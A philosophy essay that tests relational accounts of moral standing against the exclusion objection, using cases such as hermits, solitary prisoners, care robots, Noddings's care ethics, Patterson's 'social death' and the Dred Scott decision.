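# Relativism and the Exclusion Objection to Relational Accounts of Moral Standing

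## What moral standing is and how relations could confer it

Relational accounts of moral standing hold that a being matters morally because of how others relate to it, rather than because of its own features, such as sentience (the capacity to feel) or rationality. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel each set out a version in a 2012 book, and much of the debate since has concerned animals and robots. Critics raise two connected objections. The first is that such accounts amount to moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a person, culture or framework. The second, the exclusion objection, is that a being would lose its standing whenever people excluded it. How serious either objection is depends on what "standing" means and what role relations play in producing it.

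### Direct and indirect duties

A being has moral standing, which many writers call moral status, if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an animal has standing if people have at least some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Outside utilitarianism, philosophers usually add that people owe this treatment to the animal, so someone who hurts it without justification wrongs the animal rather than merely doing something bad. Some also think standing comes in degrees. Common opinion gives the highest degree to babies and people with severe cognitive impairments as well as to other adults.

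A duty is direct when it is owed to the being it concerns, and indirect when it is owed to someone else. A visitor who hits a child breaks a direct duty to her. If he tears apart her teddy bear, he breaks an indirect duty, because the duty concerns the bear but is owed to the child. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, writes of teddy bears, pencils and football flags in this way. He says they deserve some care, but only because their owners have standing, and he calls their status "derived".

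The two kinds of duty can forbid the same act, so we cannot tell from good treatment alone which kind applies. Kant, for instance, condemned cruelty to animals because it might lead us to mistreat human beings, and on that reasoning animals have no moral standing.

Relations plainly create some duties, and everyone in the dispute can accept this. The visitor's duty about the bear comes entirely from the child's attachment. A parent has a reason not to kill her own child that a stranger lacks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she has it in addition to the reason everybody has. This extra reason does not give her child a higher standing than the child next door. The relational account, at least on its most ambitious reading, makes the stronger claim that relations give a being standing in its own right.

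### The properties view and two doubts about it

The standard explanation of standing is the properties view, on which a being has standing because of features of its own. Coeckelbergh reduced it to a short argument, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out again. In slightly different words it runs:

1. Property P suffices for moral status S.
2. Entity E has P.
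3. So E has S.

Philosophers disagree about which property P is. For Peter Singer it is the capacity to suffer, and for Tom Regan it is being the subject of a life. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), which defends the properties view against the relational one, favours cognitive qualities such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness. The argument is valid whichever property P is, so an opponent has to dispute a premise.

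The schema can only show that a being has standing. Showing that a being lacks it requires the further premise that nothing has standing without P or some other qualifying property. Müller makes that step explicit when he reconstructs the usual argument against robot rights, which says that whatever fails the requirements has no rights, that robots fail them, and that robots therefore have no rights.

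The relational view grew out of doubts about both lines of the schema. The doubt about line 2 comes from the old problem of other minds. Consciousness and the capacity to suffer are inner states, and Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, argues that we cannot observe them directly in anyone else and so can never be certain that they are there. This problem still motivates relational accounts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a relational framework for dealings between people and AI systems, calls the root of the problem "epistemic", a matter of what we can know.

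A different suspicion about line 1 is that human beings choose which property counts. Coeckelbergh remarks that nobody has a "Book of Values" in which to look it up, and people have chosen many different properties. Gunkel's review *Mark Coeckelbergh* (2013), which discusses the 2012 book, lists rationality, speech, consciousness, sentience and suffering as candidates that philosophers have favoured at different times. In their joint chapter, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel add the political charge that people with power have used such lists to justify abusing those who did not qualify.

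These doubts are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that properties are irrelevant. Someone can be unsure whether fish feel pain and still be sure that it matters whether they do. The doubts also apply to relations. Coeckelbergh writes that if philosophers simply replace properties with relations, one can still ask how anybody knows what the relations are or which of them carry moral weight. He therefore also wants to change the question philosophers ask about moral standing.

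### Responding first, finding properties afterwards

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that the schema, in which we test an unclassified entity for P and then decide how to treat it, has the order backwards. We meet other beings already in some relationship to us, and in responding to them we treat them as someone who counts or as something that does not. We look for properties only afterwards, and we "find" the ones that justify what we were already doing. One of their examples is industrial farming, which defines animals as raw material for food and clothing. On their view, a theory of why pigs do not count would come after the practice and excuse it.

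They present this as a reversal of a problem raised by David Hume, who doubted that one could derive what ought to be from what is. The properties view goes from an "is" (this creature is sentient) to an "ought" (we ought to spare it pain), while the relational view goes in the opposite direction.

An obvious objection is that our relationships already depend on properties, since people cuddle a kitten and not a brick because of what kittens and bricks are like. Henrik Skaug Sætra, one of the critics whom the joint chapter answers, concludes that the relational view is really a version of the properties view. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to abolish properties, but they deny that we have access to a being's properties apart from how it appears to us within a relationship. They suggest that the properties view may really be a version of the relational one. This reply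 is stronger as an account of perception than of morality. Even if we see a kitten's pain only through our relationship with kittens, the pain could still be what gives us the reason to stop hurting it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this shared position from different directions. Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the "face" of another person calls for a response before one knows anything about what that person is. Levinas restricted this to human beings, and Gunkel extends it to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh is more concerned with what shapes an encounter before it happens: the words available ("it" or "he", "machine" or "companion"), the habits of a household or nursing home, the technology, and the religious background of a culture. He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for all of this. In later work he adds that people help create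 moral status by declaring it, which makes it a kind of social fact.

Gunkel's starting point is ambiguous in a way that matters for exclusion. If the call for a response comes before any decision of mine, then a being can have a claim on me even if I ignore it. If its standing depends on how I decide to respond, then my ignoring it seems to mean that it has no standing. The joint chapter says both that we are under an obligation to respond before we know what the other is and that moral status depends on "how we decide to respond".

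### Three claims about relations and standing

Much of the difficulty in assessing the relational view comes from a run of claims that sound alike. Coeckelbergh's example of Paro, a care robot in the shape of a baby seal, helps to pull them apart. Elderly people who have a Paro stroke it, talk to it and take care not to let it fall. Suppose a woman in a nursing home has lived with hers for a year. Someone who thinks that this relationship bears on Paro's moral standing could mean any of the following:

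- *Descriptive:* she came to treat Paro as something she must not hurt by living with it, and not by checking its properties.
- *Epistemic:* her life with Paro is evidence about whether anyone owes Paro anything.
- *Constitutive:* her life with Paro makes it the case that people owe Paro something.

The descriptive claim is about ascription, which means treating or describing a being as having moral standing, whether or not it has any. The claim belongs to psychology and sociology and has some support there. Müller describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons. People evidently respond to things as if they were someone without first establishing that they are. But nobody would infer that the triangles had moral standing. Sven Nyholm,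 another critic whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, accepts that Gunkel is probably right about the order in which we think, but still holds that mental properties help to determine which treatment is appropriate. These two views are consistent, which is good evidence that the descriptive claim does not settle the moral question.

This descriptive reading is enough for parts of the relational literature. Coeckelbergh's 2012 book, as Gunkel quotes it, replaces the question of what moral status is with a question about "the conditions for an entity to appear as having a certain moral status". The joint chapter ends by calling for empirical research into how people decide what standing others have.

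Other passages are epistemic. Coeckelbergh answers the sceptic about other minds by saying that we already have "knowledge-in-relation", a mostly unspoken familiarity that comes from living with a being. He thinks philosophers should ask the people who design and use robots before saying what robots are. John Danaher, whose "ethical behaviourism" Müller discusses alongside the relational view, similarly claims that a being's observable behaviour towards us can be enough to justify believing that we have duties to it.

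Evidence can mislead, however. Müller objects to Danaher that having good grounds to believe something doesn't make it true. An engineer might design a robot so that people will believe it has standing. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises the same objection to the relational approach. It argues that our ways of relating to others are often mistaken and that companies design social AI to evoke moral responses, so we need some further ground for telling proper ascriptions of status from improper ones. This criticism is fairly easy to accept if the claim is only that relations are evidence of standing, because evidence is always evidence of something else. A supporter of the properties view could agree that the woman in the nursing home knows things about Paro that a visiting philosopher does not, and add that, if she is right, the things she knows are facts about Paro.

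According to the constitutive claim, relations confer standing. The attitudes, practices or declarations of others give it to a being that would otherwise lack it. The texts support this reading too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that moral status is "decided and conferred" according to social relationships that anyone can observe, and that an AI's moral status is not inherent but a "socially constructed recognition". Coeckelbergh writes that a robot's standing "grows within the moral relation" and "is not prior to it". Müller quotes a blunter line from the 2012 book: "Who is the architect, who constructs moral status? We humans do".

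Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, takes both authors to mean that relations constitute moral standing. He imagines a robot gardener that shows every outward sign of distress when its owner treats it harshly for poor weeding. As a realist, Torrance thinks there are correct answers to whether the robot is suffering and whether the owner is wronging it, though we may never find them. A whole society could therefore be mistaken, either by showing great concern for robots that feel nothing or by denying concern to robots that feel a great deal. On the relational view as Torrance understands it, there is no correct answer beyond the attitudes and habits a society settles on.

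Coeckelbergh guards against this reading to some extent. In a passage that Gunkel quotes, he says his approach is attractive only "if it is not understood as an alternative moral ontology", that is, as a better description of what moral reality contains. He also insists that some ascriptions of status are better than others, and he and Gunkel prefer to call their position a form of ethical pluralism. These remarks deserve weight, but it is hard to take them as withdrawing the constitutive claim altogether. In their joint chapter, written more than a decade after the book, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel still speak of conferral and present the relational approach as an alternative to deriving status from properties. It would not be an alternative if the claim were only descriptive or epistemic, because Singer could accept that people usually respond first and reason later, or that farmers know things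 about pigs that he does not, and still hold that the capacity to suffer is what counts.

Critics therefore aim the exclusion objection at the constitutive claim. An account of what gives people moral standing may well imply that slaves had none, whereas an account of how slaveholders came to treat people as property does not, and neither does the observation that slaveholders were badly placed to recognise slaves' standing. If relations confer moral standing, a being that everyone shuns has none, and nobody can wrong it by shunning it. But slaves, outcasts and disabled people had moral standing even where those around them refused to acknowledge it, so critics conclude that relations do not confer it.

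## The exclusion objection, premise by premise

Let R stand for whatever way of relating to a being is supposed to give it standing, such as caring for it or treating it as someone who counts. The exclusion objection then runs as follows:

1. A being has standing if and only if others relate to it in way R.
2. Nobody relates to some beings in way R.
3. So those beings have no standing.
4. But those beings do have standing.
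5. So line 1 is false.

Two stock examples are a hermit who lives entirely alone and a prisoner in solitary confinement. Both come from a 2012 article by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, reprinted in *African Environmental Ethics* (Chemhuru, 2019). In *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, Mosakas (2024) calls the difficulty "the problem of social isolation" and includes it among his objections to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh.

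The argument is valid. Lines 1 and 2 entail line 3, and line 3 contradicts line 4, so anyone who accepts line 1 has to reject line 2 or line 4.

The "if and only if" in line 1 combines two claims. The first is that relations are sufficient for standing, so anything others relate to in way R has it. The second is that relations are necessary, so nothing else has it. The exclusion objection attacks only the second claim. A relationalist could therefore try to give up that claim and keep the first.

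The constitutive claim is meant to explain what standing consists in, so it should hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. Critics can therefore test it with an imagined person whom nobody has ever acknowledged. If we agree that other people could still wrong him, we have good reason to doubt line 1. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may distrust invented cases, since they think moral questions arise in concrete encounters, but critics can also point to real hermits and solitary prisoners.

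### Can relations give standing without taking it away?

Müller doubts that a relationalist can keep half of line 1. While discussing Danaher's behaviourism, he writes down two principles about robots:

- (R) If people believe that robots have moral status, then robots have it.
- (RR) Robots have moral status if and only if people believe that they have it.

His (R) is a principle, not the relation R in the numbered argument. He lets the reader replace "believe" with "behave as if", "afford" or "relate to as if", so the principles also cover the relational view. He finds it "hard to see how someone might accept (R) but not (RR)". Such a person would have to say that our belief can give robots moral status but cannot take it away.

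(R) does not entail (RR). (R) does not cover robots that nobody believes in, just as "if it rains, the street gets wet" does not cover burst pipes. There is also nothing odd about an act creating something that a later change of mind cannot undo. A person who makes a promise can't cancel the obligation by changing his mind, and a couple who adopt a child do not stop being her parents when they stop thinking of themselves that way. Müller gives no reason why moral standing could not work similarly.

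A relationalist who says that relations add standing and never remove it could mean two things. She might mean that once others have accepted a being, it has standing for good. This protects a man whose village casts him out at forty, but not a baby whom everybody rejected from birth. Alternatively, she might mean that relations are one source of standing among several. The baby then has standing from some other source, which the relationalist has to identify.

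The natural candidate is a property such as sentience, and Mosakas defends roughly this kind of view, which he calls a hybrid approach. He holds that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and that either sentience or sapience (roughly, higher intelligence that includes self-awareness) is enough for it. He adds that relations can give "intrinsic moral worth" to things that have neither, for example through their symbolic value, and that some robots might acquire worth this way without being conscious. He does not accept (R) exactly as stated, because he reserves the term "moral status" for conscious beings. But his view has the structure that Müller finds hard to imagine, since it allows relations to add moral worth to a thing without a mind but does not allow shunning to remove a conscious being's moral status.

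The hybrid approach avoids the exclusion objection, but in a way that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would probably reject. Properties now account for the standing of the hermit, the prisoner and the rejected baby, and relations matter mainly for robots and other things without minds. The old doubts about properties also return. Mosakas can accept them because he regards our uncertainty about other minds as a practical limit on an otherwise highly plausible account.

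The hybrid approach also suggests that Müller, whose two principles are about robots, is right about robots without minds. Suppose that sentience and relations are the only two sources of standing, and that no present robot is sentient. A robot would then have standing exactly when people related to it in the right way, and would lose it when they stopped. So (R) implies (RR) for robots without minds but not for human beings, and the human cases are the ones that make (RR) look so bad. Müller himself points out that if some society thought that red-haired women lacked moral status, nobody would conclude that they really lacked it.

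The remaining question is whether Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that relations are necessary for moral standing. In a 2018 passage that Müller quotes, Gunkel wrote that moral status "does not necessarily depend on what the other is in its essence". Müller dismisses the word "necessarily" as "artful hedging", but it may matter more than he allows, because it leaves room for cases in which standing does depend on what a being is. In their 2025 chapter, however, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use almost the same sentence without that word, writing that moral status "does not depend" on the other's essence. They also write that "(the absence of) social relations" helps to turn animals from a "who" into a "what". This remark could describe how animals come to look to us, but if it is a claim about standing itself, it implies that a being without the right relations has none.

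The chapter has no separate reply about isolated beings, so line 1 fairly states the view on its constitutive reading, although Gunkel's earlier wording shows that a weaker version was available.

### Is shunning a relation?

Whether line 2 is true depends on what counts as relating to a being in way R. A defender might count any relation at all. People who shun a man would then relate to him, since they have to notice him to avoid him. Owners would relate to what they own, and torturers to the people they torture. Even a prisoner in solitary confinement would relate to the jailer who locks his door and brings his food. Coeckelbergh's early work could be used to support this reply. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, he treats humans and robots as "relational entities" whose identity depends on their relations with others. On that view, nobody stands outside all relations, not even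 a castaway, who thinks in a language that other people taught him.

But people also own gravel, avoid puddles and beat carpets. If owning, avoiding and beating confer standing, then gravel, puddles and carpets have it. Nearly everything people deal with would qualify, and we could no longer infer from something's having standing that we could wrong it. The reply also has the strange consequence that, if harming counts as a relation of the right kind, the industrial farming that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise gives pigs moral standing by slaughtering them.

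The obvious repair is to restrict R to favourable relations, and people who write about the relational view often describe it that way. According to *Dangerous liaisons*, supporters of the view derive human moral status from practices through which people "come to respect and morally value others". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want "mutual recognition" to replace domination. But a shunned being receives neither respect nor recognition, so this restriction makes line 2 true again.

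A more promising intermediate position includes in R those hostile relations that make sense only towards someone we already regard as a person, such as humiliation and revenge. A judge who sends a man to solitary confinement treats him as responsible for what he did, so on this view the prisoner has standing and the gravel does not. But the view gives no standing to the many beings who are neither recognised nor hated because nobody thinks about them. It also makes the prisoner's standing depend on his jailers' hostility, so he would lose it if they forgot why he was there and left a machine to feed him.

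A relationalist can also widen R to include past relations. Every hermit had a mother, and someone usually looked after him as a child. This covers most human beings, but not a baby whom everyone abandoned at birth or a deer in a valley that nobody visits. It also implies that a discarded toy still has moral standing if a child once loved it.

### Whose relations count?

One can also deny line 2 by pointing out that the shunned have relationships with one another. Outcasts share food, and prisoners tap messages to each other through the wall. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh partly allow for this reply when they write that a nonhuman entity's interactions "with humans and other beings" could give rise to moral duties. Elsewhere in the same chapter, though, they say that moral status depends on how the other stands in relationship "to us".

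If "us" means the people who do the shunning, the outcasts' care for each other does not count toward their moral standing. The 2026 chapter *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* lists two related problems, dependency on human recognition and anthropocentric bias, among its five principal objections to the relational approach. A relationalist who wants to protect outcasts should count the outcasts' relations with each other.

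This helps people who are shunned in groups, but not a hermit. It also leaves open whether anyone else must respect the standing that outcasts give each other. Suppose one outcast cares for another. If this gives the second man standing only among outcasts, the villagers who burn down his hut do not wrong him, and we are close to relativism. If one person's care is enough to give him standing that everyone must respect, it is hard to explain why Müller's fondness for his pencils does not give them the same standing.

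We also need to know who or what can confer standing. Suppose anything can. Two toy robots that a manufacturer has programmed to greet and protect each other would then both have standing, even if no living creature ever came near them. It is tempting to rule this out by requiring that whoever confers standing must have it already. The rule would be:

*x* has standing if and only if some *y* that has standing relates to *x* in way R.

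This rule is circular, so it can fail to settle who has standing. Imagine two outcasts, Anna and Ben, who care for each other and whom everybody else shuns. Each has standing if the other does, so the rule is satisfied whether both have standing or neither does. We could know every fact about who relates to whom and still not know whether it is possible to wrong Anna. The rule is even consistent with nobody in the universe having standing, because if nobody has it, nobody can confer it.

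One could break the circle by supposing that some beings have standing from another source and pass it on. Line 1 would then be false of those beings. Anna and Ben would still lack standing unless they were among those beings, because nobody outside their hut relates to them in way R.

The relationalist does better to separate the power to confer standing from the possession of it, and could say that anyone able to respond morally to others can confer standing, whether or not that person has it. This removes the circle. But the ability to respond morally is a property, and the relationalist must now justify choosing it, just as Singer must justify choosing the capacity to suffer. The view also oddly implies that a hermit who carved a wooden dog and grew devoted to it could give the dog moral standing while having none himself.

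Perhaps the hermit can confer standing on himself. He presumably cares about what happens to himself, and if that counts as relating to a being in way R, line 2 is false of nearly every adult. But caring about what happens to oneself is a property of the individual, so an account that bases standing on it is a version of the properties view. Such an account also fails to secure standing for a prisoner whom years of isolation have left indifferent to his own fate.

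Another option is to base a being's standing on how others would relate to it, whether or not anyone actually does. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, compares the relational view to a well-known theory of colour, on which things are red because they look red to certain observers under certain conditions. Similarly, a being would have standing because it awakens moral regard, such as respect, affection or distress at its mistreatment, in certain observers under certain conditions. Köhler offers this as a plausible version of the relational view but allows that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel might not accept it. On the colour theory, a tomato in a dark cellar is still red if all that matters is how it would look in daylight. In the same way, a hermit could have standing because a decent visitor would respond to him with concern, even if no visitor ever comes.

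This is the best reply to line 2. It avoids the circle and covers people who are entirely alone. But its verdicts depend on which observers and conditions we choose, since a visitor who despised hermits would feel no concern for them.

Köhler illustrates the difficulty with an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They made small talk and played a game, and the robot asked for a hug. An adult then ordered Robovie into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler thinks a child in this position would plausibly feel a bond with the robot and be upset for it. In fact, a person in another room was controlling the robot. Köhler argues that once someone shows us the remote control, we take back our judgement that Robovie deserves moral consideration.

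So the observers who matter must be people whose ability to recognize minds is working properly. To know when it is, we have to know something about which things have minds. Köhler is arguing against the hope of settling the moral standing of robots without philosophy of mind, but his point also applies to the hermit. The visitor whose concern reveals the hermit's standing is a good observer partly because she is right that he has thoughts and feelings. We may then suspect that he has standing because of those thoughts and feelings, and that her concern is a response to them.

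### The hermit, the prisoner and the limits of caring

Line 4 is the claim that beings outside the relevant relations still have standing. Metz reaches it while considering two ideas that a reader might draw from African moral philosophy. One is that moral standing belongs to harmonious relationships themselves. The other is that persons have standing, but only as members of a community. He finds hints of these ideas in remarks by Desmond Tutu and Ifeanyi Menkiti, though he is careful not to attribute either view to them. He objects to both ideas on the grounds that hermits and people in solitary confinement are "surely worthy of moral consideration for their own sakes".

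Metz also considers people who live with others but treat them badly. Much African thought treats becoming a person as an achievement, so someone who is cruel or quarrelsome is less of a person in the sense of having less virtue. Metz replies that someone who falls short as a moral agent can still be wronged. This applies to the prisoner, who may be in solitary confinement because he attacked other inmates.

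Metz has advanced a relational account of his own for more than a decade, as he recounts in a later chapter, *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status*. His account concerns what beings are capable of, so it does not require anyone to be in a relationship already.

He supports line 4 mainly by appealing to a conviction that he expects readers to share. To test that conviction a little further, suppose a hiker comes across the hermit's hut, kills him and takes his stove. Nearly everyone would say that she wronged him. A relationalist can agree, because the hiker did meet him. On Gunkel's version, the hermit's face calls for a response as soon as she sees it. The same answer covers anybody in a position to rob or strike the hermit, since they have already encountered him. But it requires that the call come before the hiker's decision to treat him as nobody.

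The answer stops working when people do harm at a distance. Suppose factory managers dump solvent into a river, knowing that someone may be drinking from it downstream. The hermit drinks and falls ill. Nobody from the factory has met him, so no face-to-face encounter has called for a response. Metz raises the same problem about wild animals, which may have no interaction with us although we can foresee that our actions will harm them. If the managers wrong the hermit, he had standing before anyone encountered him. The relationalist could reply that poisoning a man is a way of relating to him, but in that sense the managers also relate to the gravel the solvent runs over, and gravel has no moral standing.

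Line 4 is less secure for some nonhuman cases. Another of the five objections in *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* is that the relational approach excludes "nonsocial AI". Someone who believes that rationality and self-awareness confer standing will think that an artificial system with those qualities has it, even if the system interacts with nobody. A relationalist need not share that belief and can accept excluding the system without much difficulty, though excluding a man in a cell is much harder to accept.

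The philosopher of education Nel Noddings came closer than most to accepting it. Her 1984 book *Caring* is a founding text of the ethics of care, which starts from relationships, such as a mother's with her child, instead of general principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, she held that both parties in a caring relationship, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", have obligations, though of different kinds. The cared-for has to respond in some way, but not necessarily by repaying the care. A baby who settles when someone picks him up has responded. Noddings thought that caring is incomplete without a response, and she concluded that our obligation to adopt a caring attitude "is limited by the possibility of reciprocity".

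This condition excludes beings who cannot respond to care, including some people with severe cognitive disabilities. It also weakens the claims of people who could respond but are out of reach. Noddings wrote that we must care for someone who is already in relation with us or has addressed us. Before that, the obligation is closer to a conditional one, in which I must care if I want to enter the relation or am able to. Metz objects that on this view we owe no aid to starving strangers far away, even when we could easily rescue them.

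Under Noddings's condition, a hermit who would welcome company can acquire a claim as soon as somebody visits him. The prisoner is worse off, because she made the obligation depend on there being no "objective conditions" that prevent us from receiving the other's response, and a prison wall seems to be one. On a literal reading of her view, the jailers could reduce what they owe him by building a thicker wall.

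Noddings was writing about when we must care for someone, but Metz reads this as a theory of who has moral standing. We can have no duty to care for a stranger and still have a duty not to kill him. This defence of Noddings works only if the duty not to kill comes from something other than caring, and an ethic that bases obligation on caring has few other sources for it.

She also had a partial remedy in her idea that caring reaches strangers, such as a daughter's future husband, through chains of people one already cares for. She returned to these chains, and to the reciprocity condition, in a 1990 reply to the philosopher Claudia Card, now online as *A Response* (2020). Chains extend the circle a long way, but they don't reach a person with no ties to anybody.

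Noddings always distinguished caring for someone, which involves direct contact, from merely caring about people, and in 1984 she was scornful of the second. She wrote that a person who cares about famine victims gives five dollars and goes on to other things. She later came to think that caring about strangers may be the foundation of justice, since nobody can care directly for all of humanity. In a still later article, *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, she tries to apply care ethics to world poverty.

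This amounts to accepting line 4, at least for distant human beings. The reciprocity condition can then no longer serve as the relation R in line 1, so something has to replace it. Metz grants that recent versions of care ethics, including Noddings's own from 1992 onwards, usually drop the old restriction, but he objects that they offer no rigorous alternative account of what gives a being moral standing.

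## Slaves and outgroups as counterexamples

Slavery tests Coeckelbergh's view more directly than the hermit case does. Unlike the hermit, slaves lived among people who denied that they counted, often in the same house. The laws, vocabulary and daily habits of entire societies reflected this denial, and Coeckelbergh thinks that such things shape how a being appears to us. Slavery also really happened, and few moral judgements are as secure as the judgement that slaveholders wronged their slaves.

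But real cases are more complicated than invented ones. Slaves had families and friends, some free people took their side, and the law occasionally protected slaves. So anyone who uses slavery as a counterexample has to specify who withheld what from whom.

### Social death

The best-known account of what slaves lost is *Slavery and Social Death*, by the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982). Patterson treats slavery as an extreme form of domination. He thinks power over another person has three sides: using or threatening violence against him, changing how he sees his own interests, and claiming an authority that makes force look like a right and obedience like a duty.

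Patterson compared sixty-six slaveholding societies, from ancient Greece to precolonial Africa and Asia, and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons" (quoted in the historian Vincent Brown's *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, 2009). "Natally alienated" means cut off from the claims that other people have by birth. A slave had parents, but nobody in power had to recognise them as such, and he could not count on keeping his children. "Generally dishonored" means a slave had no public honour of his own to defend.

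Patterson calls this condition social death. The slave is alive, but he has no recognised place among other people except through his master. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, Patterson held that slavery began as a substitute for physical death and rejected the usual definition of a slave as property.

Orlando Patterson defines slavery by broken ties, so the condition he calls social death comes very close to one in which a relational account would leave someone with no moral standing. Nobody whose opinion carries weight treats the slave as someone who counts morally. If his standing depended on such treatment, the masters would have destroyed it when they cut him off from his family, and nothing they did to him afterwards would wrong him.

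Brown thinks Patterson's concept of social death describes the ideology of slaveholders, and that many later writers have mistaken it for the slaves' actual condition. Masters did not feel bound to recognise their slaves' families, but slaves formed families anyway. Patterson knew this, and wrote that because a slave's kin relations were illegitimate, "they were all the more cherished". Social death is therefore mainly a status that masters ascribed to slaves by refusing to acknowledge their social ties.

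### *Dred Scott v. Sandford*

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1857 decision in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* is an unusually explicit refusal of this kind. Dred Scott was born a slave. In 1834 his owner, an army surgeon named Emerson, took him from Missouri to Illinois, where slavery was illegal, and in 1836 to Fort Snelling, in a territory where Congress had banned it. There Scott married Harriet, who was also a slave. Emerson brought them back to Missouri in 1838 and later sold them and their two daughters to John Sandford.

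Scott sued Sandford for assaulting and imprisoning all four of them. Sandford answered that Scott was his property and that he had only "gently laid his hands upon him", as an owner was entitled to do. The two sides agreed on the facts, including that Sandford had done no more to the Scotts than he could lawfully do if they were his slaves.

Scott relied on the federal court's power to settle disputes between citizens of different states. Sandford was a citizen of New York, so the court could hear the case only if Scott was a citizen of Missouri. Sandford objected that Scott could not be a citizen because he descended from Africans whom traders had brought to the country and sold. Seven of the nine justices ruled against Scott, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's edition of the opinion, *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. The introduction describes Scott as lacking "standing",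 but there the word means the legal right to sue.

Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote the court's opinion. He asked who had belonged to "the people of the United States" when the Constitution was adopted, and answered that white people at the time had regarded black people as "beings of an inferior order" with "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In this notorious line, Taney was reporting what others believed. He said it was not the court's task to decide whether the laws were just.

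But Taney based his decision in the case on that report. On his account, black people, whether slave or free, had only the rights that "those who held the power and the Government might choose to grant them". He cited a long list of practices as evidence, including a 1717 Maryland law under which a free black man who married a white woman became a slave for life, and the bans on marriage between black and white people that Massachusetts passed in 1705 and 1786.

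The Declaration of Independence was an obstacle for Taney because it states that "all men are created equal", and he admitted that these words "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he inferred from the signers' treatment of slaves that they could not have meant to include black people, since their conduct would then have been flagrantly inconsistent with their principles. He added that no later change in public feeling could alter the meaning of the Constitution.

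This reasoning at least has the right form for an account of citizenship, because a government can make a foreigner a citizen by declaring him one. Legal personhood can work in the same way. In his dissent, Justice Benjamin Curtis quoted a North Carolina judge who had held that slaves were legally property and that "they became persons" the moment their slavery ended. If a master signs the papers freeing a man at noon, the man's legal status changes then, but it would be absurd to say that nobody could wrong him at eleven.

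Curtis also showed that Taney had the history wrong. When the states ratified the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that preceded the Constitution, free black men were citizens in at least five of them and could vote on the same terms as white men. In June 1778 the delegates from South Carolina proposed adding the word "white" to the clause on the rights of free inhabitants. Two states voted for the change, eight voted against it, and one was divided. So even white people did not all share the opinion that Taney called "fixed and universal."

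### From ascription to standing

Taney inferred attitudes from old statutes, but psychologists can ask people directly. *The Ascent of Man* (2015), by Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau, Adam Waytz and a colleague, reports seven studies in three countries. Participants saw the well-known drawing of human evolution, in which a stooped, ape-like figure becomes an upright modern human. They then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how "evolved" they considered the average member of various groups. On average, American participants rated Americans above 90 and Muslims below 80. People who gave an outgroup low ratings were more likely to support torture and violent retaliation against it. This open dehumanisation also rose immediately after attacks such as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

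These studies measure how evolved people say a group is, which is only a rough guide to whether they ascribe moral standing to its members. They cannot measure whether the members have that standing. If ascribed and actual standing were the same, then after a bombing in Boston it would have become less serious to harm people who had nothing to do with it, because strangers rated their group as less evolved.

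The slaveholders' society did not confer on slaves a standing that ruled out enslaving them, but enslaving them still wronged them. So the standing that made this a wrong did not depend on that society conferring it.

The qualification in the first step matters, because slaveholding societies sometimes gave slaves some recognition. In the 1790s a ship's captain was tried for murdering a captive. A Massachusetts law punished a black person who struck a white one with a severe whipping, which at least treated him as answerable for what he did. A relationalist might say that slaves therefore had some standing, and that masters wronged them whenever they broke the rules that protected them. But this counts only the excesses of slavery as wrongs, and not slavery itself. Scott's case shows the problem. According to a dissenting opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court, Missouri's courts had held for nearly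 thirty years that a slave became free if his owner took him to live where slavery was illegal. A St. Louis jury found for Scott, but in 1852 the state's supreme court abandoned the rule and reversed the judgment. If standing depended on what Missouri acknowledged, holding the Scotts wronged them until that ruling and then stopped wronging them. Slaves who had never left Missouri lacked even this claim to freedom, and holding them wronged them too.

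The inference refutes any account on which standing depends on what a society, or its dominant part, recognizes. It does not show which property gives people standing, or even that any property does. It also does not yet refute an account on which recognition by anyone is enough, since somebody cared about nearly every slave.

### What a critic of slavery could appeal to

A woman in Missouri in 1857 might tell her neighbours that Sandford is wronging Dred Scott, and they might reply that everybody they know thinks otherwise. If she holds the properties view, their reply is irrelevant, because she can be right even if nobody agrees with her. She can defend her claim by pointing out that Scott feels pain, reasons, loves his daughters, and wants to be free badly enough to spend years in court.

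Justice John McLean argued in roughly this way in his dissent, writing that a slave "bears the impress of his Maker" and is "not a mere chattel". Being made by God is arguably a relation and not a property, but no legislature can grant or withdraw it. McLean also held that ownership of human beings does not arise from nature and exists only where local law creates it, so he could treat the slave's humanity as a fact and his status as property as a local invention.

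Mosakas quotes the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who says that anyone who rejects part of common-sense morality must show that it rests on errors such as poor reasoning, false empirical beliefs or ignorance of relevant facts. For many free people in Missouri, slavery was common sense, so the critic on the properties view must meet this demand. She can do so by showing that her neighbours have false beliefs about what slaves can think and feel, or that they reason badly from true ones.

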